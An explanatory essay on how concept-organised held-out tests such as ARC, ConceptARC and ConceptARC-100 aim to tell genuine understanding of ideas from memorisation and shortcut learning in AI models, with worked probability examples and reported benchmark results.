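# Concept-organised held-out tests: telling understanding from memorisation in AI models

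## What a test score is meant to show, and how memorisation spoils it

Researchers use concept-organised held-out tests to find out whether an AI model has grasped an idea or has only stored answers. In such a test, each group of problems tests a single idea, such as "inside and outside". The problems in a group look different and range from easy to hard, and the testers keep some of them out of the model's training data. These steps are necessary because a model can get a problem right either because it works out the answer or because that problem, or a very similar one, was in its training data.

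### How models learn and how researchers test them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build them. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on a smaller, specialised set of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers. Programmers don't write rules for recognising a face or adding two numbers. The network develops its own rules during training, and because these are spread over a huge number of weights, developers mostly find out what a model can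 do by testing it.

AI models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers and an agreed way of marking them. Each problem is called an item and is marked right or wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: something to predict, a standard collection of data split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, in which the model has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey picture. Current methods get about 99.87% of the evaluation pictures right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

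A program that stored every training picture with its label would score 100% on those pictures but could not label any others. Researchers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model only on that part, the held-out items. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the held-out items has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the training examples.

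Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out what a held-out score supports. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the held-out problems and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their correct answers, and let $\ell$ be the penalty for an answer, say 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The benchmark yields the average penalty

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The researcher wants to know the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of fresh problems from the same source. The benchmark average is a sound estimate of this if there are enough items, they are drawn independently from one distribution (one source with its particular mix of problems), and they are independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. With 1,000 items and a true success rate of 80%, luck alone typically moves the score by a little over one percentage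 point.

None of these conditions involves understanding, and they support only a claim about a model's performance on more problems of the same sort. Any larger claim, for instance that a model with a high score on one collection of photographs can recognise objects in general, needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend.

### A shortcut that both halves share

A random split makes the training and test sets as similar as possible. The estimate depends on that similarity, but the similarity also means that any accidental pattern in the data appears in both sets.

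As a toy example, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fit the original data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same source, however many, could not have shown which rule the network was using.

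A pattern like this is called a shortcut. It gives right answers on a test without using the idea the test's makers wanted to measure. To expose it, a tester needs out-of-distribution items, which come from a different kind of problem than the training examples. In this case, an item with the star in the wrong corner is enough.

A classic real case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai, setting aside 20% of the patients at each for testing. They scored it by AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The model reached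 0.931 on the held-out scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on the scans from Indiana, where it had not been trained.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so knowing which hospital a scan came from helped a lot in predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the image and ranked each scan only by its hospital scored 0.861 on the joint test. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test scans, helped by a small metal token that technicians place on the patient and that looked different from site to site. This cue doesn't help when all the scans come from a single hospital system, and on those tests the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

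In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew training groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two systems had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on held-out scans from the same two systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai (9.9% of patients there against 0.1% at the NIH), the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough, since only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. But the rise to 0.899 does not depend on the Indiana data, and it shows that a held-out score can improve for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

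The problem persists in much larger models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time the questions from six popular image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The same team then fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public training set of ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, again without any images, that model outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base version was a year older than the benchmark, so earlier exposure to the questions is an unlikely explanation. Cues in the wording and structure of the questions were enough for the model to generalise well in the statistical sense.

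### From exact recall to working it out

In the X-ray studies the held-out items were, as far as anyone can tell, new to the model. Testers cannot count on that with models trained on the internet. Contamination, the presence of test items or versions of them in training data, breaks the condition that nobody trains on the evaluation items, and outsiders usually have no way to check for it. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them. This can restore a fair ranking, which Hardt thinks is mainly what benchmarks are good for, but it does little to show whether the top model has understood anything.

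Memorisation means answering from stored training examples instead of working the answer out. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. According to *Learned or Memorized* (2026), a study of models that write code, one prominent definition covers only word-for-word reproduction of training text. That definition is too narrow for judging test scores, because a model can benefit from a training example without repeating it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes work in which models piece memories together from similar or partly overlapping passages. Generalisation means succeeding on items that differ, slightly or greatly, from the training examples.

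So memorisation and understanding are better treated as two ends of a scale than as separate categories. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also describes a scale, from reciting long passages to reasoning from scratch. Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 9.40 and the journey lasts 85 minutes. The training data may have contained this exact question with its answer, 11.05, which the model repeats. Or they may have contained the same question about a bus, a near-copy of the kind that Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a semantic duplicate in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. A model trained on hundreds of timetable questions may have a routine that works for morning trains but fails when a journey runs past midnight. Or it may add hours and minutes correctly in any setting, and also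 work backwards from the arrival to the departure. The answer is 11.05 in all four cases, so this question cannot show where on the scale the model stands. A question about a journey past midnight, or one that gives the arrival time and asks for the departure, would narrow it down.

Chess allows a test of this sort because players know some positions by heart and have to think about others. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), language models that did not reason step by step played at the level of random moves when the positions had little precedent. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but each additional amount of it improved play less in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones.

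*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes degrees of generalisation. A system shows local generalisation when it handles new examples from a familiar source, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given new photographs. It shows broad generalisation when it handles a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It shows extreme generalisation when it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those it has met before. A randomly held-out set of items measures only local generalisation.

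### A test in which every task is new

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure the broad degree of generalisation. He argued that a system can become highly skilled at any fixed task if it has enough training data, or if its developer writes enough of their own knowledge into the program. Its score on that task then reveals little about how it would handle another. His historical example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the method in, so the credit belonged to the developer. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before.

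An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and asks the solver to apply the same change to a new grid. In a small example modelled on one of Chollet's, the first pair begins with a row of seven cells, with red at the left end, blue at the right end and black in between. Afterwards, the red cell is immediately to the left of the blue one. The second pair begins with a column of five cells, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. Afterwards, red is directly above blue. The test grid is a row of six cells with blue at the left end and red at the right end. The rule is to move red towards blue until they touch, so the correct answer puts red in the second cell and leaves the rest black. A solver that used the rule "move red five cells to the right" would get the first pair right but fail on the second.

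Most real tasks are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average. The solver has to produce the whole answer grid, including its height and width, and gets three tries but no partial credit. People need about 30 seconds for an average task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The original corpus has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private.

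The design tries to limit how much a system can raise its score through prior knowledge or training data. To keep prior knowledge small, and equal for people and machines, Chollet listed the knowledge the tasks assume: that objects hold together and persist, that some processes have a goal, how to count to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry or being inside and outside. The tasks contain no language and no pictures of real things. Each task gives only a few demonstrations, so a solver has little material for finding a statistical pattern. Every evaluation task should be new to both the system and its developers, which is the purpose of the private set. Chollet also made most of the tasks by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

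Chollet warned in the 2019 paper that the ARC tasks may overlap in their ideas and so leave room for shortcuts, and that nobody had yet shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) added in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that a solver that gets one counting task right may have used some other method that happens to fit that task, so they wrote groups of tasks around single concepts. This problem matters more now that models get nearly perfect scores on the original corpus, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes, because those scores don't show what the models have learned.

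Anyone who wants a score to show that a model understands an idea has to work out how to write a group of items that tests that one idea, and how to keep the items unseen when models train on much of the internet. It is also unclear whether the method works for dangerous abilities, where the score is supposed to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

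## What counts as understanding a concept

Anyone writing a group of items to test whether a model understands a concept must first define what counts as understanding it. Concept-organised tests use a functional definition, which concerns only what a solver can do. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argued that understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts. Their opening example is the concept of a barrier, which covers chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs. Knowing about fences may help a person see quickly how chess pieces move, or sympathise with a friend who is stuck in debt.

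This definition leaves consciousness aside. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023), a study of whether language models grasp what speakers imply, mentions a well-known thought experiment in which someone in a room follows written instructions for manipulating the symbols of a language they don't know. Philosophers disagree about whether this person understands the language and whether understanding needs subjective experience, and grid puzzles can't settle either question.

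Giving a correct definition of a concept is not enough to show understanding. A student can recite that a prime number has exactly two divisors and still call 51 prime. *PotARCin* describes a similar failure, known as "Potemkin understanding", in models that write a correct program for a puzzle's rule and then misjudge examples of the same rule. A high test score is also at best evidence of understanding, because a model can get one by using a shortcut.

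### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score a solver obtains, from competence, the ability that testers take the score to show. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains that a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", and that people fail to follow a long, convoluted sentence because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

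Good performance and understanding can each occur without the other. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, going second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. He is certain to score one point out of two, a remarkable result against such opponents, without needing any skill at chess.

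Infants show the opposite, competence without performance. They drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall, but in psychologists' puppet shows they stare measurably longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone interprets this as evidence that infants do know unsupported objects fall, and that poor control of their hands may hide this knowledge.

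Language models can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about sentences with nested clauses, where the solver has to match a verb to a distant subject. One team found that people did better than models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, models matched or outperformed people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

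Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount models' successes, and hardly ever to excuse their failures. A low score on a concept group does not prove that the model lacks the concept. Researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again, which sometimes confirms the failure. In Firestone's example, researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might have been what kept it from speaking English. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

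### Why ten items can be better evidence than one

One reason to group test items by concept is that many strategies can give the right answer to a single item. Suppose the demonstrations in a grid puzzle start with a blue frame, a small red square inside it and a large green square outside it, and end with the red square removed. The intended rule is to remove whatever is inside the frame, but removing the red shape or the smallest shape also fits the demonstrations. If the test grid has the same arrangement, all three rules give the right answer.

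The argument's other premise is that a shortcut is unlikely to solve many items that share only the concept. Another item might put a large green square inside the frame. Others might ask the solver to recolour whatever is outside, or replace the frame with a ring of dots. A solver that relies on colour or size will eventually get one wrong. If both premises hold, success across the group is evidence that the solver has the concept, and Moskvichev and colleagues call it strong evidence when the items vary in complexity and abstraction.

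The strength of that evidence depends on how different the items are. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to each item with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that it gets ten items right is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}.$$

Suppose also that a solver with the concept would get everything right, and that a tester starts out thinking the solver is equally likely to have the concept or to be using this shortcut. After one success, the concept is twice as likely as the shortcut. After ten independent successes, it is 1,024 times as likely.

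Now suppose all ten items come from one template, say the red-square puzzle with the frame in ten different places. The colour shortcut then works on all ten or on none, so its chance of a perfect score is still about one half, and ten successes give little more evidence than one. If the items come from $k$ unrelated templates, the chance is $(1/2)^k$, however many items there are.

A collection of puzzles called RAVEN had this weakness. A program generated its 70,000 puzzles, which are modelled on a well-known intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and picks the missing figure from eight candidates. The program made the wrong candidates by altering an attribute of the right one, such as its colour, so a solver could find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. Odouard and Mitchell report that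 networks trained on the candidates alone could get more than 90% right.

The figure of one half also matters. A shortcut that works on nine items in ten would get all ten right about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$). A solver that has the concept but gets one item in ten wrong would do the same, so we could not tell the two apart from their scores alone.

The 1 in 1,024 chance applies to a single shortcut fixed in advance. If a model's training tried a thousand unrelated shortcuts on the items in the group, the chance that at least one of them got all ten right would be about 62%. One reason to hold the items out is that training then cannot favour a shortcut just because it happens to fit them.

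Real items are seldom fully independent. *PotARCin* tests each ARC rule in five ways, which include repairing a faulty example and working backwards from an answer. On the original ARC training tasks, models passed all five between 7.4 and 18.5 percentage points more often than they would have if the five results were independent, partly because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in all five ways. Multiplying the pass rates for individual items therefore doesn't give a reliable pass rate for a real group. Further variants also exposed more failures. *PotARCin* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten sets of tests on each of 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. The model failed at least one set on 15 of the 20, although random variation in its answers may account for some of these failures.

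### Hard cases for the definition

Block's best-known example is a machine that would pass any test of this kind, if it could exist. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In the example, a very large team of programmers writes down all those in which one party's side makes sense. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It could talk sensibly about barriers, or anything else, in as many settings as the hour allowed. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

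If Block is right, the functional definition of understanding is incomplete, because how a solver produces its answers also matters. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Testers can leave that dispute open, because they need only evidence about machines that exist. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, figures that Block admits are arbitrary, then there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument requires only a logically possible machine, which is fair for an argument about what intelligence is. But no actual model can hold a table of that many conversations, while a table of answers to a few hundred published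 items would fit in a small file. Lookup tables are therefore a practical threat to a fixed public test, but much less of a threat when the items are new and varied.

A model trained on a million variants of "inside and outside" is a harder case to judge, but a more realistic one, since developers have already trained models on ARC's public training tasks. By the functional definition, understanding depends on how widely the model can use the concept, not on how it learned it. The model therefore understands the concept if it can also handle settings unlike any of the million, but not if it can handle only further variants of the same kinds. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so he could still call the model unintelligent because it needed a million examples. That judgement is about how the model learned, so it is compatible with saying that the model now understands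 inside and outside.

Odouard and Mitchell tried a smaller version of this with two neural networks, MRNet and SCL, which they trained on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles. Both networks judged each candidate separately, so the flaw in the candidates could not help them. Odouard and Mitchell then made new puzzles by hand about two concepts from the training puzzles, sameness (something stays constant along a row) and progression (something increases or decreases).

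| Network | 10,000 RAVEN test puzzles | 210 new sameness puzzles | 80 new progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

People average 84% on RAVEN's own test set, so SCL looked better than human until it was tested on the new puzzles. Both networks solved a puzzle in which colour stayed the same along each row but failed one in which the inner figure in each cell had the same shape as the outer figure. They scored above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight candidates, so they had learned something that carried over to the new puzzles, but much less than their RAVEN scores suggested. Odouard and Mitchell expected people to find the new puzzles easy but had not yet tested people on them, so part of the drop may reflect harder puzzles.

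Finally, a model could use a rule that no human would use but that always works. Computers normally add in binary, using only the digits 0 and 1, which is not how children learn to add at school, but their answers still count as correct. Millière and Rathkopf think that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at adding, because it could not handle new ones, whereas a model with a general procedure could be competent however strange the procedure was. They call the contrary assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". Block agrees. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but their minds worked by different mechanisms. He objects to the lookup machine because of the particular way it works, not because it is unlike us.

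So a strange rule that always works passes the functional test. But in practice, testers know only that a rule has worked on the items they tried.

### Whether the concepts have to be humanlike

Mitchell and several colleagues argue that, for many purposes, models need to grasp the abstractions people use if they are to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways that people can follow. They make an exception for work such as finding new patterns in protein sequences, where a non-human way of reasoning may be an advantage. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), classified the rules that models gave for their answers to grid puzzles and found that models missed the intended idea considerably more often than people did. The team does not call a working but unintended rule incorrect, but is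 concerned that such rules tend to depend on details of the grid format and may not carry over to anything else.

Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a good starting point for investigation, but they don't require a model to match them. They focus on how general and flexible the model's procedure is, and they regard this as an empirical question that researchers should approach by examining the inside of the model as well as its answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect scores from a model but excuse people's errors as slips.

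Others would judge understanding by results. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as good a claim to know it as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a similar spirit in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. As Johnson describes it for the University of California, they judge AI as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence of what it can do. This evidence has three levels: adequate conversation, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the leading models have already reached the first two.

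Centaur is a model that predicts human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of it, argues that matching people's behaviour does not show that a model has the same cognitive processes. This objection to judging by results is stronger against the claim that a model thinks as people do than against the more modest claim that it can use a concept.

The RAVEN experiment gives some support to each side. The networks had scored impressively despite a narrow grasp of two concepts, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But testing them on better-chosen items was enough to reveal this, and nobody had to ask whether they reasoned like people. For the functional question, then, a humanlike rule is a useful sign that success will carry over to new settings, but not a requirement. It matters more when people have to work alongside the model or predict what it will do.

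Even a test scored only on answers favours human concepts. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote their items from their own intuitions about people's core concepts, and they decided which puzzles count as cases of "inside and outside". A few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule, so a model that consistently follows a rule other than the one they intended can lose marks without making a reasoning mistake.

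## Groups of test items built around one concept

How much a concept group can show depends on which items are in it. Odouard and Mitchell chose sameness and progression for their new RAVEN puzzles because both networks they tested, MRNet and SCL, had already solved some problems involving each concept. The new puzzles used these concepts in different ways, and both networks' scores fell.

Results on individual puzzles gave some idea of the limits of each network's understanding. Both networks solved a puzzle in which the number of sides of a single shape increased along each row. Only SCL solved the one with several such shapes in different positions, and neither network solved the one in which the number of objects increased. A person would probably see all three puzzles as cases of the same idea.

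Odouard and Mitchell also tried the method on ARC, using the program that came second in a 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The program had solved one task in which the answer was the colour of the topmost stripe, and another in which every object moved to a red boundary. They wrote 14 variations on "top and bottom", of which the program solved four (29%), and 12 on "boundary", of which it solved one (8%). They offer these figures only as an illustration.

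They acknowledge that the new items do not come from the same distribution as the training data and are not independent of each other. SCL's score of 62% on the sameness puzzles therefore summarises its performance on 210 chosen cases. It does not estimate SCL's success rate on an unlimited supply of such puzzles, as a score on randomly held-out items would, and another writer might have chosen harder or easier cases.

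### Sixteen concepts, ten handmade tasks each

Moskvichev and colleagues turned the method into a benchmark, ConceptARC, in 2023. They chose 16 concepts, each central to at least one of Chollet's published tasks. Six concern position: above and below, inside and outside, centre, horizontal and vertical, top and bottom in a flat picture, and top and bottom where shapes overlap. Two concern properties: filled and not filled, and same and different. The other eight are actions: clean up, complete a shape, copy, count, extend to a boundary, move to a boundary, extract objects, and put in order.

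Each concept has ten new handmade ARC tasks, and each task has three test grids instead of the usual one. That makes 30 test grids per concept and 480 in all. The solver gets three guesses at each test grid, and each grid counts separately towards the group's score. Some later papers call the 480 test grids "tasks", which makes the benchmark sound more varied than it is, because the three grids in each task share a rule.

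Three tasks from the sameness group show how much its items vary. In one, the solver keeps the objects that have the same shape and removes the rest. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid into two halves, and the solver copies both if they are identical but only the left one if they differ. A routine for matching outlines could solve the first task, but not the second, where only direction matters. The third requires the solver to compare two whole pictures and then use the result to decide what to copy.

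The team made the ConceptARC tasks easy on purpose. Many of Chollet's tasks are hard even for people, and a test on which every program does badly shows little about how the programs differ. The top two programs in the Kaggle competition had scored 21% and 19% on Chollet's hidden tasks, but their scores on ConceptARC were about 23 percentage points apart.

To get a human comparison, Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online and gave most of them 17 tasks each, with one test grid per task. Some were "minimal" tasks, the simplest examples of a concept the team could devise, included to catch people who weren't trying. The team excluded 67 participants for failing these or for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers, and typically had 8 to 14 answers left for each test grid.

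The overall results, now out of date, were 91% for people on average, 52% for the winning Kaggle program and 25% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4's score depended on how the team ran the test. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports 19% when the model's answers contained no randomness and 25% when they contained some. Fuller instructions and one worked example raised the score to 33%. On the minimal tasks, GPT-4 solved 69% when it received the grids as text, while a version that could take images solved only about a quarter from pictures. Both tests used the same concepts, so at least part of the failure on pictures must have come from reading or describing the grids.

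Scores for each concept are more informative than the average. The winning Kaggle program got 77% on extending lines to a boundary but only 23% on copying. It had no general idea of either concept. It searched its author's list of 142 operations for a chain that turned each demonstration input into its output, so a low score may mean only that the list lacked a suitable operation. Human scores varied much less, from 83% on ordering to 97% on cleaning up.

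People and programs also made different kinds of errors. People often made slips, such as getting the size of the answer grid wrong by one, or gave up and submitted a blank grid. Some of their other errors were near misses, as when one person copied an object into the right place but also deleted the original. The programs' errors were harder to interpret. In the two examples that Moskvichev and colleagues print, the winning program's answers show no sign of copying or of extending a line.

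Moskvichev and colleagues note that the benchmark is small and that few people tried each test grid. They also note that a few tasks have more than one reasonable answer, and that a few others allow a shortcut because the correct answer is an unchanged copy of the test grid. The Kaggle programs could produce such a copy by default, and GPT-4 could easily spot the pattern. The team argues that no single shortcut is likely to solve most of a group. This is a better reason to trust a high group score than to trust small differences between scores, since solving two of ten tasks by luck raises a group's score by 20 points.

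### Building tasks from parts

Ten tasks per concept is about as many as a small team can write with care, and these ten have been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, describe a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts. It assembles each task from three parts:

1. A layout sets the scene. One example is a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers around the grid.
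2. A selector picks out what will change, for instance the objects inside the rectangle.
3. An action changes it, for instance by recolouring the selected objects green.

Together the three parts form a small program that turns an input grid into an output grid. Each run generates a new scene that fits the layout, so a single task can have as many demonstrations and test grids as the testers want. Changing one part produces a different task. For example, changing the selector to pick the objects above a reference object produces an "above and below" task.

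The concept determines which combinations the generator may use. Eight of the concepts, which Mondorf and colleagues call predicate concepts, mainly restrict the selector. In an "inside and outside" task, the selector has to depend on what contains what, but the action can be almost anything. The other eight, the action concepts, mainly restrict the action. In a "count" task, for example, the program must display a number. The parts also have to fit together, so a selector that needs a container is only paired with a layout that has one. The generator then rejects programs that match an original ConceptARC task, removes duplicates, and favours parts it has used less often.

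With this generator, Mondorf and colleagues made ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each concept. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. They reviewed every task by hand. In one round of checks, they corrected the 6.2% of tasks that had inconsistent rules or demonstrations that left the rule unclear. A second reviewer then judged 99.75% of the corrected set valid. To find duplicates between concepts, they ran pairs of programs on each other's input grids and looked for pairs that always gave the same answers. They found five such pairs and replaced them.

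The team also asked an annotator to name the concept behind each task without seeing its label. The annotator chose the intended one of the 16 concepts in 96.75% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. So the tasks are recognisable as examples of their concepts, at least to one careful person who knows the list. This doesn't show that a solver needs the concept. If the objects inside the frame were always the smallest ones, an annotator would still call the task "inside and outside", but a solver could use size alone. There is some protection against this, because the generator can require the demonstrations to vary in relevant properties, and an accidental pattern is less likely to hold across all ten test grids.

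### Scores on the generated tasks

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. All eight are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and the study did not include the leading proprietary models. The best of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5%. It had one attempt at each test grid, whereas people and programs had three in 2023. The team also ran it on the original ConceptARC, so the two sets of tasks can be compared.

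| Concept | Original handmade tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 98% | 83% |
| Complete shape | 79% | 77% |
| Above and below | 93% | 73% |
| Inside and outside | 80% | 58% |
| Order | 73% | 40% |
| Same and different | 96% | 36% |
| Count | 91% | 33% |
| All 16 concepts | 87% | 63% |

The other models also did worse on the new tasks, and the average for all eight fell from 54% to 31%. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original tasks in training, because they reviewed the tasks and judged the new ones no harder. They report no scores from people to support that judgement. Contamination also doesn't easily explain the pattern in the table. All 16 original groups have been public equally long, yet Qwen3.5-27B lost 60 points on "same and different" and only two on "complete shape". With 30 test grids per original group, chance may explain some of the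 unevenness, but it is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The new tasks must differ from the old ones in some way that matters more for some concepts than for others. For counting, the team suggests the difference may be how the answer displays the total. In most of the original tasks the total appears as a separate bar, whereas in the generated ones it appears on top of the input grid as coloured bars or stripes. If this explains the fall from 91% to 33%, the model can count the objects but has trouble displaying the total. Two groups of tasks with the same label can thus give very different results, and "33% on counting" is a score on one particular set of counting tasks.

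### Solving one test grid and solving all ten

Because each generated task has ten test grids, Mondorf and colleagues could also check whether a model applied a rule consistently. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%.

These two figures are easier to interpret next to what pure chance would produce. Suppose the model had an independent 63.5% chance on every test grid, whatever the task. It would then solve at least one grid on practically every task, and all ten on about

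$$0.635^{10}\approx 0.01,$$

or 1% of them. The actual results are much more bunched. On about a quarter of the tasks the model got everything right, on 7% it got nothing right, and on the remaining 70% it solved some test grids and failed others that follow the same rule.

The 70% could come from a partial rule or shortcut that happens to work on some grids, or from the right rule applied with mistakes. Getting all ten right is a strict standard for a model that makes such mistakes. If it knows the rule but gets one grid in 20 wrong, it would fail that standard on 40% of tasks. Without human results on the same standard, it is hard to say how low 23% is. The tasks themselves probably didn't cause most of the failures, since on 69% of them each of the ten test grids was solved by at least one model.

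An experiment with a much smaller network supports the idea of partial rules. VARC has 18 million adjustable weights, and Mondorf and colleagues trained it from scratch on only the demonstrations of the 1,600 tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and got all ten right on 2% of the tasks. When the team used the generator to produce 24 demonstrations per task and trained VARC again, it solved 77.4% of the same test grids and all ten on 58.3% of the tasks, more than any of the large models. More demonstrations rule out more wrong rules. However, VARC learned each task through training, whereas the large models had to work out the rule from three examples in the prompt, so the result does not prove that the large models fail for the same reason.

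### How tasks cluster inside the models

Mondorf and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity to see whether a model treats two "inside and outside" tasks as related, which scores cannot show. After each layer of a network, its state is a long list of numbers. The team recorded this list once the model had read the third demonstration, and averaged it over eight different sets of demonstrations for the same task. This gives one point in a many-dimensional space for each task and layer.

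They then measured whether tasks with the same label lie close together. Take a task $i$, a task $j$ with the same label and a task $k$ with a different one. If $h$ stands for a task's list of numbers and $d$ for the distance between two such lists (based on the angle between them), the measure is the probability

$$P\big(d(h_i,h_j)<d(h_i,h_k)\big).$$

The measure is 50% if the label is unrelated to the arrangement. The team could calculate it for four kinds of label because every generated task comes with a record of its parts.

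| Label shared by the tasks | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks cluster mainly by the layout of their grids. In later layers, they cluster mainly by the action required, most strongly at layer 39. Tasks that require moving objects are close together, even when they belong to different concept groups, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". Three other models showed a similar shift.

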